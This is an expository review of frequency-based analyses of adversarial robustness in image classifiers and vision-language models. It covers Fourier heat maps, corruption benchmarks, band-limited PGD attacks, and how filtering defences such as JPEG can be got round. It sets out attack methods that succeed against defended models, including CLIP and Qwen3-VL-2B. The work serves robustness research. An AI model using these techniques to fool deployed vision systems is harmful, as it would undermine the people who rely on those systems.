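Tsuzuku and Sato had a theoretical reason to test waves. A convolutional layer applies the same small kernel at every position, so if it treats opposite edges of the image as joined, it can make a wave stronger or weaker but cannot change its frequency or direction. The same holds for a stack of such layers with no nonlinear steps between them, so the change that disturbs the stack's output most is a single wave, mixed in some proportion across the colour channels. Layers that shrink the image blend a few waves together, and the most disruptive change is then a combination of those waves. Real networks have nonlinear steps, so the argument only suggests which changes to test.

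Tsuzuku and Sato added the same wave to every image and counted how often the network changed its prediction. On CIFAR-10, they changed each pixel value by at most 10/255. The most effective wave for each of four architectures changed between 51 and 82 per cent of predictions, while random noise within the same limit changed 5 to 8 per cent. Changing one pixel at a time had almost no effect. On ImageNet, they used one wave for four networks, and it changed 35 to 50 per cent of predictions at 10/255. The ImageNet networks were most sensitive to frequencies in the middle of the range.

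The heat map of Yin and colleagues records errors instead of changed predictions. For each position (i, j) on the Fourier map, they build a striped pattern U with an L2 length of 1 that contains only that wave, and add it to the image X:

$$\tilde{X}_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

The number v sets the length of the perturbation, and r is randomly +1 or −1. Each colour channel is perturbed independently. For CIFAR-10, v is 4 and the error rate is averaged over 1,000 test images. For ImageNet, v is 15.7 and the error rate is averaged over the whole validation set.

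These perturbations are large. A length of 4 spread over the 1,024 pixels of one CIFAR-10 colour channel means a typical change of 0.125 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The peaks of the wave reach about 45/255 on CIFAR-10 and about 25/255 on ImageNet. A person sees the stripes clearly but still recognises the object.

The naturally trained CIFAR-10 model made many errors when perturbed at any frequency except the lowest. Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training removed most of the errors at high frequencies but made the model somewhat worse at the very lowest. Gaussian augmentation had the same two effects on ImageNet. Yin and colleagues checked the result with random noise limited to a band of frequencies, always with an L2 norm of 8. With noise confined to a 3×3 square around the lowest frequency, the naturally trained model had less than half the error rate of the other two. With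 high-frequency noise, the other two models did far better.

The naturally trained model probably copes with the lowest frequencies because photographs already contain large waves at those frequencies. In the idealised image used earlier, a typical coefficient in one colour channel is about 1 between 1 and 2 cpi and about 0.13 between 8 and 16 cpi. A wave of length 4 is therefore about four times as strong as a typical coarse wave and thirty times as strong as a typical fine one. Photographs differ a lot in lighting and background, so a network has to cope with large coarse variation during ordinary training, which never includes fine waves nearly that strong.

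Researchers still use heat maps and related methods. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) uses them to compare networks with 90 per cent of their weights removed, and reports that its own method loses less accuracy at low frequencies than other methods for making networks sparse. Other studies apply the idea to models that take both images and text. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) added noise of equal size to the images given to two such models, one frequency band at a time, and found that accuracy fell most in the bands where the models were best at detecting patterns. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) found that low-frequency, high-frequency and full-spectrum noise made vision-language models about equally unstable. The map of a naturally trained CIFAR-10 classifier therefore does not reliably predict the sensitivity of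 other kinds of model.

### Average noise and the worst case

A heat map shows a model's average error under one wave at a time. An attacker is free to combine many waves and to choose their strengths, positions and colours for each image. The difference is easiest to see with a linear score, which multiplies each frequency coefficient by a weight w and adds up the results. One wave of length v changes the score by v times its weight. The best combination of K waves with the same total length changes it by

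$$v\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \dots + w_K^2}$$

If the weights are equal, a perturbation that combines K waves can change the score √K times as much as a single wave of the same L2 norm, or ten times as much for 100 waves. A band can therefore look safe on a heat map and still be easy to attack, because the map shows the effect of each wave alone, and half the time that wave pushes the score in the harmless direction.

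Errors on the map also do not prove that a model is vulnerable to small attacks, because the map's perturbations have a length of 4 in each colour channel, far more than the usual attack budgets allow.

Yin and colleagues warn against placing too much weight on the high frequencies. The naturally trained model fails under average-case noise at nearly every frequency, so they expect a deliberate search to find errors easily at low frequencies too. For the same reason, they think JPEG compression, which several groups had proposed as a defence because it removes fine detail, will not stop a determined attacker. They also found that PGD perturbations against the adversarially trained model concentrate at low frequencies.

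Designers of defences have nevertheless kept the premise that adversarial vulnerability is a high-frequency phenomenon. Yan, Yin and colleagues (2022) start from it in *Wavelet Regularization Benefits Adversarial Training* and build a smoothing step into an adversarially trained network. They cite the network's low error at high frequencies on a Fourier heat map as evidence for the method. They also report tests with strong attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are much better evidence about worst-case perturbations.

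### The price on corrupted images

The maps suggest that a model that has shifted towards low frequencies should do better on images with grain or blur and worse on images with fog, because fog changes the picture gradually across the frame. Yin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 kinds of damage at five levels of severity. They compared the three training methods with the two networks behind permanent filters from the previous section and with a model that used AutoAugment, a mixture of image transformations that an automated search had selected for accuracy on clean images. All rows except the last give accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five severities.

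| | Natural | Gaussian augmentation | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 96 | 94 | 87 | 92 | 94 | 97 |
| Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 83 | 74 | 54 | 78 |
| Gaussian blur | 73 | 79 | 82 | 89 | 65 | 88 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 73 | 82 | 88 | 95 |
| Reduced contrast | 82 | 57 | 77 | 69 | 78 | 95 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77 | 83 | 81 | 83 | 68 | 86 |
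| Mean corruption error (lower is better) | 100 | 98 | 108 | 89 | 144 | 64 |

Gaussian augmentation raised accuracy on shot noise, the grain in photographs taken in poor light, by 24 points and lowered accuracy on fog by 18. Adversarial training had the same two effects, but it also lowered accuracy on clean images by nine points, so roughly half of its loss on fog may be a general loss of accuracy. It lowered accuracy on reduced contrast by only about five points, less than on clean images. Gaussian augmentation is clearer evidence of a frequency trade-off because it lowered accuracy by 25 points on reduced contrast and by fewer than three on clean images.

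Adversarial training has a higher average accuracy than natural training, but a worse mean corruption error (mCE). The two measures weight the corruptions differently. If E(f) is the error rate of model f for corruption k at severity s, and f₀ is the naturally trained model, then for K corruptions

$$\text{mCE} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\sum_s E_{k,s}(f)}{\sum_s E_{k,s}(f_0)}$$

which the table gives as a percentage. Each corruption contributes a ratio, so a corruption that the natural model handles well counts heavily. On fog, the natural model is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the adversarially trained one 27 per cent, a ratio of 2.7. On shot noise, adversarial training nearly halves the error rate, from 32 to 17 per cent, which only lowers the ratio to about 0.5. A reader who sees only one of the two measures could come away with the wrong idea of whether adversarial training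 helps.

The filters test the explanation more directly, because they make a network favour one end of the spectrum without adding noise in training. As predicted, the low-pass filter improved accuracy on noise and blur and lowered it on fog and reduced contrast. The high-pass filter lowered accuracy on every corruption in CIFAR-10-C, most of all on the high-frequency ones. On ImageNet, the very mild high-pass filter raised accuracy on fog from 57 to 65 per cent and on reduced contrast from 44 to 49 per cent, but lowered it on noise. The low frequencies that a network uses on clean images can therefore lower its accuracy in fog.

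AutoAugment does not simply trade robustness at one end of the frequency spectrum for robustness at the other. It improved accuracy on every corruption except pixelation, even though Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast transformations, which resembled the test corruptions. On ImageNet, its heat map had the largest area of low error around the centre. It was still less robust than the naturally trained model at some frequencies.

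Varied training also worked when a model was trained on all but one of the corruptions at a given severity and tested on the one left out. For 12 of the 13 corruptions that could be tested this way, accuracy was higher than after natural training, and accuracy on fog rose from 90.0 to 90.6 per cent. Some of the gains are less impressive than they look, since training on speckle noise is much like training on shot noise.

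### Noise with the spectrum of fog

If training on noise at high frequencies protects a model against high-frequency corruptions, training on low-frequency noise ought to protect it against fog. To test this, Yin and colleagues measured how much fog typically changes each frequency component and generated random noise with the same strength at each frequency. They trained a network on images with this "fog noise" and then tested it on fog. The accuracies are in per cent:

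| Severity of fog | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural training | 96 | 95 | 94 | 91 | 74 |
| Training on fog noise | 91 | 87 | 81 | 72 | 46 |

Training on fog noise made the network less accurate at every severity, by 28 points at the highest. Yet its heat map improved at low frequencies, correctly showing that the network had become better at withstanding individual coarse waves. This improvement did not help against a real corruption made up of coarse changes.

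Yin and colleagues suspect the cause is that photographs contain more low-frequency than high-frequency content, which makes coarse waves harder to learn to ignore than fine ones. A network that ignores coarse waves also discards much of the information it needs.

Another likely cause is that a spectrum leaves out most of what makes fog look like fog. The fog noise draws the strength of each wave independently, whereas in fog the waves line up to form smooth patches. Fog also washes out the image, so part of the change depends on the image's content, and noise drawn independently of that content cannot reproduce it. A network can learn very different things from two perturbations with the same average energy at every frequency. This is one of the strongest results against treating frequency as a full description of what makes a feature fragile.

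### Does adversarial training work by selecting low frequencies?

Some researchers go further than Yin and colleagues and treat the shift to low frequencies as the reason adversarial training works. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* calls adversarial training a "frequency selector". Its main evidence is a score named Occluded Frequency, which is how far the network's output for a chosen class falls after one sets all of an image's DCT coefficients at one frequency to zero and transforms the image back. A large fall means the network depends on that frequency.

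The study compares a naturally trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with adversarially trained ones. In every model, the lowest frequency had the highest score. The naturally trained model also had substantial scores at middle and high frequencies, where the adversarially trained models' scores were close to zero. The scores are differences in raw outputs, which have no common scale across models, so the shape of each curve matters more than its height.

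A second experiment uses a method from Ilyas and colleagues. It starts from a randomly chosen image and alters it until a network's internal representation of it matches that of a target image, so the alterations show which features the network responds to. The alterations were mostly at middle frequencies for a naturally trained network and mostly at low frequencies for an adversarially trained one. The non-robust features in this test were below the highest frequencies.

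The theoretical part of the paper is weaker. It argues that an attacker who wants to keep the sum of the absolute pixel changes small should leave low frequencies alone, because this sum is at least as large as the change in the zero-frequency coefficient:

$$\|x - x'\|_1 \ge |X_0 - X'_0|$$

The inequality is correct, but it holds for every coefficient. Each coefficient of the Fourier transform is a sum of pixel values multiplied by numbers of magnitude 1, so none can change by more than the sum of the absolute pixel changes. The proposition therefore gives an attacker no reason to prefer one frequency over another.

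Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, reach a similar view from an adversarially trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. They low-pass filtered the test images, keeping the central 16 by 16 square of the Fourier map, a quarter of the components. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 76.7 to 74.2 per cent, so the network made little use of the removed frequencies. Accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255 rose from 43.1 to 46.1 per cent.

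Against another attack, Carlini-Wagner (CW), the filter raised accuracy from 39.8 to 63.8 per cent, and most of that gain came from deleting only the outermost quarter of the components. Such a large gain from a mild filter suggests that the attack was not designed to counter it. An attacker who accounted for the filter would probably undo much of the gain.

Huang and colleagues also found that the first-layer kernels of the adversarially trained network were smoother than those of a naturally trained one, as Wang, Wu and colleagues had in 2019. Over training, the ratio of low to high frequencies in the first layer's output rose from 1.0 to 2.0 in the naturally trained network and from 1.0 to 6.4 in the adversarially trained one. But this ratio counts only the output's average value as low-frequency and everything that varies across the image as high-frequency. Adding a constant to the output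 would raise the ratio without changing which image frequencies get through, so the ratio is weak evidence about whether the layer passes on more coarse shape than fine detail.

These experiments support the claim that adversarially trained networks depend mostly on low frequencies, but they don't show that this dependence makes the networks robust. If it did, other ways of shifting a network towards low frequencies should also protect it from attack. However, when Wang, Wu and colleagues smoothed a naturally trained network's kernels by hand, most of its vulnerability remained.

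Low frequencies are also vulnerable to attack. The perturbations that cause errors in the network of Huang and colleagues lie mostly at low frequencies, and they succeed on more than half of the images. A simpler explanation is that a network trained against attacks favours low frequencies because the large coefficients are there. Coefficient size also separated A from B in the invented example.

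### Trade-offs between the two ends of the spectrum

In *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) tried to get robustness to both high- and low-frequency corruptions by training a network to specialise in each and averaging the two networks' predictions.

They trained the high-frequency specialist with Gaussian noise and blur, and added a penalty to the training loss on the total variation of the first layer's output. Total variation is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring values. The penalty discourages the layer from responding to fine detail or noise with rapid oscillations. They trained the low-frequency specialist by randomly changing the contrast of the training images.

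The table shows errors in per cent for ResNet-18 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Training for all of them also used AugMix, which blends several randomly altered versions of each training image. The corruption error is a plain average, not divided by a baseline.

| Training | Error on clean images | Mean error on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix only | 11.8 | 40.9 |
| With contrast changes | 11.8 | 39.1 |
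| With Gaussian noise and blur | 13.2 | 32.5 |
| With total variation penalty | 14.8 | 35.9 |
| With penalty, noise and blur | 16.0 | 31.5 |
| Two AugMix networks, averaged | 10.9 | 39.1 |
| Two networks with noise, blur and contrast changes, averaged | 11.0 | 29.0 |
| Two specialists, averaged | 11.7 | 25.9 |

In single networks, every step towards high-frequency robustness raised the error on clean images, by up to 4.2 points, and also raised it on fog and similar corruptions. Training with contrast changes did not raise the error on clean images but helped less overall. Averaging the two specialists gave the lowest error on corrupted images. The fairest comparison is with two identical networks, both trained on noise, blur and contrast changes. Against these, the specialists' error was three points lower on corrupted images and 0.7 points higher on clean ones. Most of the improvement over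 plain AugMix therefore comes from more varied training and from averaging two networks, with a smaller part from having each network specialise in different frequencies.

The contrast result seems to contradict the fog-noise experiment. Saikia and colleagues point out that contrast changes are a low-frequency perturbation, and that training on them improved accuracy on fog, frost and brightness changes. This training also improved accuracy on some kinds of noise but reduced it on blur.

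The two findings are compatible because of how a contrast change works. It multiplies the difference between each pixel and the average brightness by a constant, so it weakens or strengthens every wave in the image, coarse or fine, by the same factor. It looks like a low-frequency perturbation because photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies. Describing both contrast changes and fog noise as "low-frequency" hides what is probably the most important difference between them, which is that a contrast change leaves the arrangement of the waves intact. A network can therefore learn to recognise the same pattern at a different strength.

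On the full ImageNet, with a ResNet-50, the specialists had a mean corruption error of 47.9, compared with 51.9 for two identical networks, and an error on clean images of 22.7 per cent, compared with 24.0. (This version of the measure divides by the errors of AlexNet, an older network.) An adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the same comparison had a clean error of 46.2 per cent and a corruption error of 94.0, worse than the 76.7 of ordinary training. The overall loss of accuracy from adversarial training on ImageNet can outweigh any gain at high frequencies like that seen on CIFAR-10.

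### Weight decay as a low-pass filter

*Frequency Regularization* (Lu, 2025), a December preprint, offers another test of whether a shift to low frequencies brings robustness by itself. It studies L2 regularisation, or weight decay, a standard technique that penalises large weights during training and involves no noise or attacks.

Lu trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 50 passes through the data, either without regularisation, with strong weight decay, or with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. He then used the Fourier transform to measure the high-frequency energy in the first layer's 3 by 3 kernels before and after training. This energy grew to about 5.5 times its initial value without regularisation, 2.4 times with weight decay and 2.6 times with dropout. The headline figure of a more than threefold suppression by weight decay is the ratio between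 the increases in energy, while the final energies differ by a factor of about 2.3. Test accuracy was 92.0 per cent without regularisation, 94.5 with weight decay and 91.7 with dropout.

The network with weight decay did more than six points better than the baseline on low-resolution images, but its accuracy fell faster as Gaussian noise increased. Lu suggests that it had become over-specialised in clean, smooth images and lacked the redundant fine features that the baseline could still use under noise.

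This measure is not enough to show that weight decay acts as a low-pass filter. Weight decay shrinks weights generally, and a kernel that shrinks evenly loses high-frequency energy without becoming smoother. The normalisation after a ResNet's first layer would also cancel an even shrinkage, so the network's behaviour need not change. Comparing high-frequency with low-frequency energy in the same kernels would show whether weight decay makes them smoother.

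In Lu's other experiment, which fits a small network to a sum of three sine curves, moderate weight decay reduces the explained variance of the slowest curve by 3 per cent and that of the fastest by 34 per cent. This result concerns response frequency and does not show which image frequencies a classifier uses.

Lu also acknowledges that the study covers one dataset and one architecture and analyses only the first layer. The network's behaviour is still informative. It did better on blurry images, as expected of a model that relies more on low frequencies, but by the reasoning behind the heat maps it should also have done better under noise. Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training do improve accuracy under noise on CIFAR-10-C, but they also expose the network to perturbations during training, and that exposure may matter more than the accompanying shift to low frequencies.

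## Attacks confined to low or high frequencies

Adversarial perturbations confined to low frequencies fool ordinary classifiers, and against some defended classifiers they work better than unrestricted perturbations. If adversarial perturbations were just high-frequency noise, these low-frequency attacks should mostly fail. Researchers have tested this prediction since 2018 by restricting the search for a worst-case perturbation to one frequency band.

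### Keeping the search inside a band

A band-limited attack is PGD with one extra operation. At every step the attacker filters the gradient, so that only the waves in the chosen band remain, and moves the image in that direction. If M is a mask with ones inside the band and zeros outside it, and F is the Fourier transform or the DCT, the step is

$$g = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\left(M \odot \mathcal{F}(\nabla_x L)\right), \qquad \delta \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\left(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(g)\right)$$

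where ⊙ multiplies matching entries and Π returns the perturbation δ to the budget. Masking does not distort the gradient inside the band: of all changes that use only waves in the band, g is the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

The sign function turns a smooth wave with 5 cycles into a square wave, which has 19 per cent of its energy in finer waves, at 15, 25, 35 cycles and so on. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness*, therefore wrote two versions of the attack, one that keeps the sign and one that moves along g itself. In the second version, the step is scaled so that the average change per pixel equals α. This version keeps the perturbation inside its band, but single pixels can change by more than ε, so the two versions are not equally strong at the same stated budget.

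### Coarse perturbations against ImageNet defences

Chuan Guo, Jared Frank and Kilian Weinberger showed in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* that an attack can succeed by changing only low frequencies. They applied the idea to the boundary attack, in which the attacker sees only the model's predictions and finds a perturbation by trial and error. Restricting the search to low frequencies reduced the number of queries needed.

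This saving does not imply that models are most sensitive to low frequencies. Suppose the lowest-frequency 1.6 per cent of the waves hold 10 per cent of a linear score's total squared weight. A random change that uses only those waves typically moves the score about 2.5 times as far as a random change of the same length that uses all of them, even though the other waves hold 90 per cent of the squared weight. An attacker who knows the gradient, however, can move the score only √0.1 times as far (about a third) with those waves as with a change of the same length that uses all of them.

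Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested whether coarse perturbations do well because they are coarse or only because the search space is smaller. They compared masks that kept low, middle, high or randomly chosen DCT components of the perturbation, and applied the mask both during the search and to the finished perturbation. The attack, which had won the attack track of a NeurIPS 2017 competition, was a version of PGD that averages the gradient over earlier steps. They attacked a naturally trained network, an adversarially trained one, and the adversarially trained one behind each of the image-cleaning steps from the competition's four best defences. They used 1,000 images and an L-infinity budget of 16/255, or 32/255 for targeted attacks, which must produce a particular wrong label.

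The low-frequency mask beat the other three masks in every setting, so a smaller search space is not the explanation. Smoothing the perturbation, or shrinking and enlarging it, worked much like the low-frequency mask. The comparison with the unrestricted attack depends on the target:

| Target and attacker | Low-frequency attack compared with the unrestricted one |
|---|---|
| Naturally trained network, attacker knows its parameters | Less successful |
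| Adversarially trained network, attacker knows its parameters | More successful with one step or with a targeted attack, no better with ten untargeted steps |
| Adversarially trained network behind a cleaning step unknown to the attacker | Much more successful |
| Perturbation from another network, defended target | Much more successful if untargeted, but targeted attacks still fail |
| Perturbation from another network, both naturally trained | No better |

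The low-frequency attack succeeded about equally often against the naturally trained and the adversarially trained network. Adversarial training mainly blocked the unrestricted attack. The trained denoiser that won the competition gave no extra protection against low-frequency perturbations.

The unrestricted attack could also have used any low-frequency perturbation within the budget. Wherever the low-frequency attack did better, the unrestricted attack had therefore failed to find the worst perturbation, and the defended model was less robust than its score against that attack suggested. The restriction probably helps because the high-frequency part of a defended network's gradient poorly predicts how the loss changes over a step as large as 16/255.

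At a budget of 16/255, the coarse perturbations were visible, while the unrestricted ones were not. Sharma and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt the L-infinity norm as a measure of how noticeable a change is. The visibility of the coarse perturbations also makes the result a weaker test of imperceptible attacks, because two perturbations with the same budget may look very different to a person. The advantage of coarse perturbations did not carry over to the 32-pixel images of CIFAR-10.

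### Where an unrestricted attack spends its budget

Yin and colleagues ran PGD without a frequency limit on every test image. They then averaged the strength of each frequency in the perturbations across the images that the model got wrong after the attack.

The perturbations for the naturally trained model were spread about evenly over all frequencies. They are high-frequency only relative to photographs, whose energy is mostly at low frequencies. The perturbations for the adversarially trained model were mostly low-frequency, with a spectrum similar to that of the photographs.

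For a linear score under an L2 budget, the best perturbation gives each wave a strength proportional to its weight, so the perturbation's spectrum shows how sensitive the model is to each wave. An even spectrum then means that a change of a given size has about the same effect at any frequency, and a low-frequency spectrum means that the model no longer responds to fine waves. Real networks are not linear, and an L-infinity attack takes the sign of the gradient, which by itself makes the spectrum more even. The sign cannot explain the whole pattern, though, because the same attack gave a different spectrum on the adversarially trained model.

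The shift also appears on larger images. *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) compares perturbations from an ordinary and an adversarially trained ImageNet model, band by band in the DCT, and finds more low-frequency energy in those from the adversarially trained model. The paper uses this to design an attack on face recognition that gets coarse perturbations by computing them on an adversarially trained face recogniser.

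Yin and colleagues connect the shift to the common finding that the gradients of adversarially trained models look like parts of objects, while those of ordinary models look like static. A common technique for visualising what a network responds to produces recognisable images by restricting its search to low frequencies. Yin and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may have a similar effect on the gradient.

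### Why removing fine detail does not stop an attacker

JPEG compression rounds the DCT coefficients of small image blocks, using the largest rounding steps for high frequencies. It could therefore work as a defence only against perturbations that are mostly high-frequency. In the naturally trained model's spectrum, much of the perturbation is at frequencies low enough to survive compression, and an attacker can move the rest of the budget to frequencies that the compression keeps.

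Suppose a linear score weights all waves equally and a filter deletes the finest three quarters of them. An attacker unaware of the filter spreads the perturbation over all the waves, so only a quarter of its effect on the score gets through. An attacker who knows about it puts the whole budget into the remaining waves, and the effect falls only to √(1/4), or half, of its unfiltered size. Testing with only the first attacker therefore makes the filter look twice as effective as it is.

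Halving the effect of the attack rarely protects an ordinary network, because the usual perturbation budgets are many times larger than the change needed to change its prediction. The filter also removes some of the information the network uses to classify the image. A test of any defence that filters images therefore has to let the attacker account for the filter when searching for a perturbation.

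### Useful features in every band

Zhang and colleagues trained a small convolutional network, MobileNetV1, from scratch on ImageNet images filtered to a single ring of frequencies 15 cpi wide, and tested it on images filtered in the same way. They also attacked a network trained on unfiltered images, limiting the attack to each ring in turn. The table gives accuracies in per cent. The network trained on unfiltered images was 73.2 per cent accurate without filtering or an attack, and an attack on nearly the whole spectrum lowered this to 0.1 per cent.

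| Band (cpi) | Trained and tested on the band | The same network, attacked in the band | Ordinary network, attacked in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 58.6 | 0.3 | 17.5 |
| 15–30 | 59.3 | 0.0 | 4.8 |
| 30–45 | 59.8 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| 45–60 | 59.5 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| 60–75 | 58.7 | 0.0 | 3.6 |
| 75–90 | 57.6 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| 90–105 | 56.2 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| 105–120 | 52.8 | 0.0 | 6.8 |
| 120–159 | 41.5 | 0.0 | 16.6 |

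Any single ring up to 120 cpi was enough for more than 50 per cent accuracy over 1,000 classes. Accuracy for most classes was similar across bands, so there was no large group of classes that the network could recognise only from low or only from high frequencies. Zhang and colleagues conclude that class information is spread over the whole spectrum and is largely redundant.

They also say there is no essential difference between the bands, which is too strong. A ring's area grows with its radius, so the ring from 90 to 105 cpi contains 13 times as many waves as the disc from 0 to 15, yet the disc supports slightly higher accuracy. This fits the earlier filtering experiments, where fine waves were useful mainly in large numbers.

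The ordinary network was hardest to attack at the lowest and highest frequencies, but attacks there were still effective. Changing only the waves below 15 cpi, about 1.4 per cent of the total, cut accuracy from 73.2 to 17.5 per cent. The table uses the version of the attack that keeps the sign function, so some of this damage may come from finer waves that the function added.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from these and other experiments that low-frequency features resist attack better than high-frequency ones. They took images that the network could classify from low frequencies alone, and attacked them in low, middle or high bands with a budget of 3/255. The network usually still gave the right label when shown only the low frequencies of the attacked image, but gave a wrong one when the high frequencies were put back. In their account, the low-frequency features survive the attack, but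 the damaged high-frequency features determine the label.

The two middle columns of the table point to a problem with this conclusion. A network trained only on waves below 15 cpi, which had only coarse features to use, fell from 58.6 to 0.3 per cent accuracy under an attack in the same band. The ordinary network kept 17.5 per cent accuracy under an attack in that band. Coarse features therefore look robust when the attack targets a network that sees the whole image and the researcher then tests the coarse part separately, but they fail when the attack targets them directly. The first test is fairly easy to pass because the filter removes any part of the perturbation above the cut-off.

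Training on low frequencies did not protect the network against attacks in other bands either. The network trained on the 0–15 band had zero accuracy under an attack outside that band, probably because its training images contained no high frequencies that it could learn to ignore.

The claim that high frequencies determine the prediction when the two bands point to different classes rests mostly on similar classes, such as six neighbouring ImageNet classes that include several kinds of spider. Given only the low frequencies, a convolutional network and a transformer both assigned images of these classes to one particular spider. As the high frequencies were added back, the predictions moved to the correct class. This is weak evidence for a general rule, because the low frequencies contain too little information to separate the species and a network would be expected to rely on the high ones.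 A stronger test would combine the low frequencies of one clearly recognisable object with the high frequencies of another.

### Two studies from 2026

Two studies from early 2026 seem to disagree about band-limited attacks on models that combine images and text. In the first, *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Farooq Wani and colleagues attacked Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about pictures, on 400 multiple-choice questions. They used PGD with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and projected the perturbation onto the band after each sign step instead of masking the gradient before the step.

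| Attack | Success rate | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 81.25% | 95.25% |
| Low frequencies only | 79.00% | 95.50% |
| High frequencies only | 82.25% | 94.75% |

The results for the low- and high-frequency attacks differ by 13 questions out of 400, which could be due to chance. The high-frequency attack did slightly better than the unrestricted one, even though the unrestricted attack could have found the same perturbations. Wani and colleagues conclude that the model's vulnerability is not confined to one frequency band.

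Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, studied CLIP's image encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers for comparison with captions. They blurred 1,000 ImageNet images by increasing amounts and measured how far the list moved from its original value. The list moved gradually for clean images and images with random noise. For images attacked with a budget as small as 1/255, it changed abruptly once the blur had removed the middle and high frequencies. They infer that adversarial perturbations depend on those frequencies.

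They support this with attacks confined to single bands. At small budgets, perturbations below about 30 cpi barely changed the encoder's output, while finer ones changed it a lot. A low-frequency attack needed a budget of about 16/255 to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack at 2/255, and at that budget it left visible wavy patterns.

Nie and colleagues also report that 89 to 95 per cent of the gradient's energy lies at middle and high frequencies in four CLIP encoders. But most of the waves lie there too. If "low" here also means below 30 cpi, the low band holds only 5.6 per cent of the waves in a 224-pixel image. In the three encoders that take images of that size, it holds 10 to 11 per cent of the gradient energy. The average coarse wave would then have nearly twice the gradient energy of the average wave, and the fine waves would hold most of the energy only because there are so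 many of them. For a linear score with these proportions, a coarse attack would need about three times the budget of a fine one. The measured factor of eight suggests that something else, perhaps the network's nonlinearity, also makes coarse attacks harder.

Their theoretical explanation adds less. Let G be a low-pass filter, P = I − G the operation that keeps the fine part of an image, and J the matrix that gives the encoder's response to small changes. They consider the direction that pulls an attacked image's representation back towards that of its blurred copy, and show that its inner product with the perturbation δ is approximately

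$$-\|J P \delta\|_2^2$$

which is negative whenever the encoder responds to the fine part of δ. They take this as proof that an attack inherently conflicts with a low-frequency constraint. But the derivation assumes that the perturbation is already fine. For a purely coarse one, Pδ is close to zero and the conflict disappears. The result says that blurring opposes fine perturbations, and leaves open why attackers should prefer them.

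The two studies mostly measure different things. Wani and colleagues test whether an attack can succeed within one frequency band, at a perturbation budget where nearly every attack succeeds. Nie and colleagues test which band does the most damage for a small budget, and therefore where an unrestricted attack concentrates. A model can be easiest to fool with high-frequency perturbations and still be easy to fool with low-frequency ones, as Zhang and colleagues found for their ordinary network.

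On CLIP, a low-frequency perturbation at 8/255 should do less damage than a high-frequency one at 2/255, yet on Qwen3-VL-2B the low-frequency attack at 8/255 succeeded 79 per cent of the time. The two studies may use different cut-offs between low and high frequencies, and changing a multiple-choice answer may be easier than moving CLIP's representation. Repeating the Qwen3-VL-2B attacks at 1/255 and 2/255, with the same cut-off as in the CLIP study, would show whether the model is really equally vulnerable in both bands.

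Nie and colleagues used their finding to build a defence. If blurring an image changes CLIP's representation of it a lot, the defence treats the image as attacked and adds a small correction that moves the representation away from its original value and towards that of the blurred copy. Under PGD at 1/255, average accuracy over 16 datasets was 1.0 per cent without a defence, 34.5 per cent with plain low-pass filtering and 58.1 per cent with this defence. Accuracy on clean images fell from 63.6 to 62.9 per cent.

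These figures probably overstate the protection. On the two datasets of scenes, the defended model was 39.8 per cent accurate on clean images and 43.8 per cent accurate under a 50-step PGD attack at 4/255. An attacker can leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under a worst-case attack cannot exceed accuracy on clean images. The attack must therefore have been far from the worst case for the defended model, most likely because the search for perturbations did not account for the defence.

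Nie and colleagues also found an attack that reduced their defended model's accuracy on ImageNet from 62.5 to 3.7 per cent. It changes the colours of the whole image along optimised curves rather than adding a small amount to each pixel, so blurring does not remove it.

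## Whether data or architecture sets the sensitive frequencies

Attacks confined to one frequency band show which frequencies a network is sensitive to, but they don't explain the sensitivity. The training images may be the cause, if a network becomes sensitive at the frequencies where it finds patterns that predict the label. The architecture (the kinds of layers in a network and how they connect) may also matter, if some designs pick up fine waves more readily than others. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, changed the images while keeping the network the same. Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, changed the network instead.

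### The margin in each band

The margin of an image is the size of the smallest change that makes the network give a different answer. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measure it separately for different sets of directions S. If F(x) is the label that the network gives to image x, they look for

$$\delta_S(x) = \arg\min_{\delta \in S} \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(x+\delta) \neq F(x)$$

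and the L2 length of this perturbation is the margin of x in S. PGD does not suit the task because it works with a fixed budget, and here the size is the unknown. They used DeepFool, which repeatedly replaces the network with a linear approximation and moves the image to where that approximation changes its answer. DeepFool finds a short route to another label but not always the shortest, so the true margins may be somewhat smaller than the measured ones.

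For a linear score w·x whose sign decides between two classes, the margin has an exact formula:

$$\|\delta_S(x)\|_2 = \frac{|w \cdot x|}{\|P_S w\|_2}$$

where P_S w is the part of the weights that lies in S. A small margin means that the score depends heavily on the directions in S.

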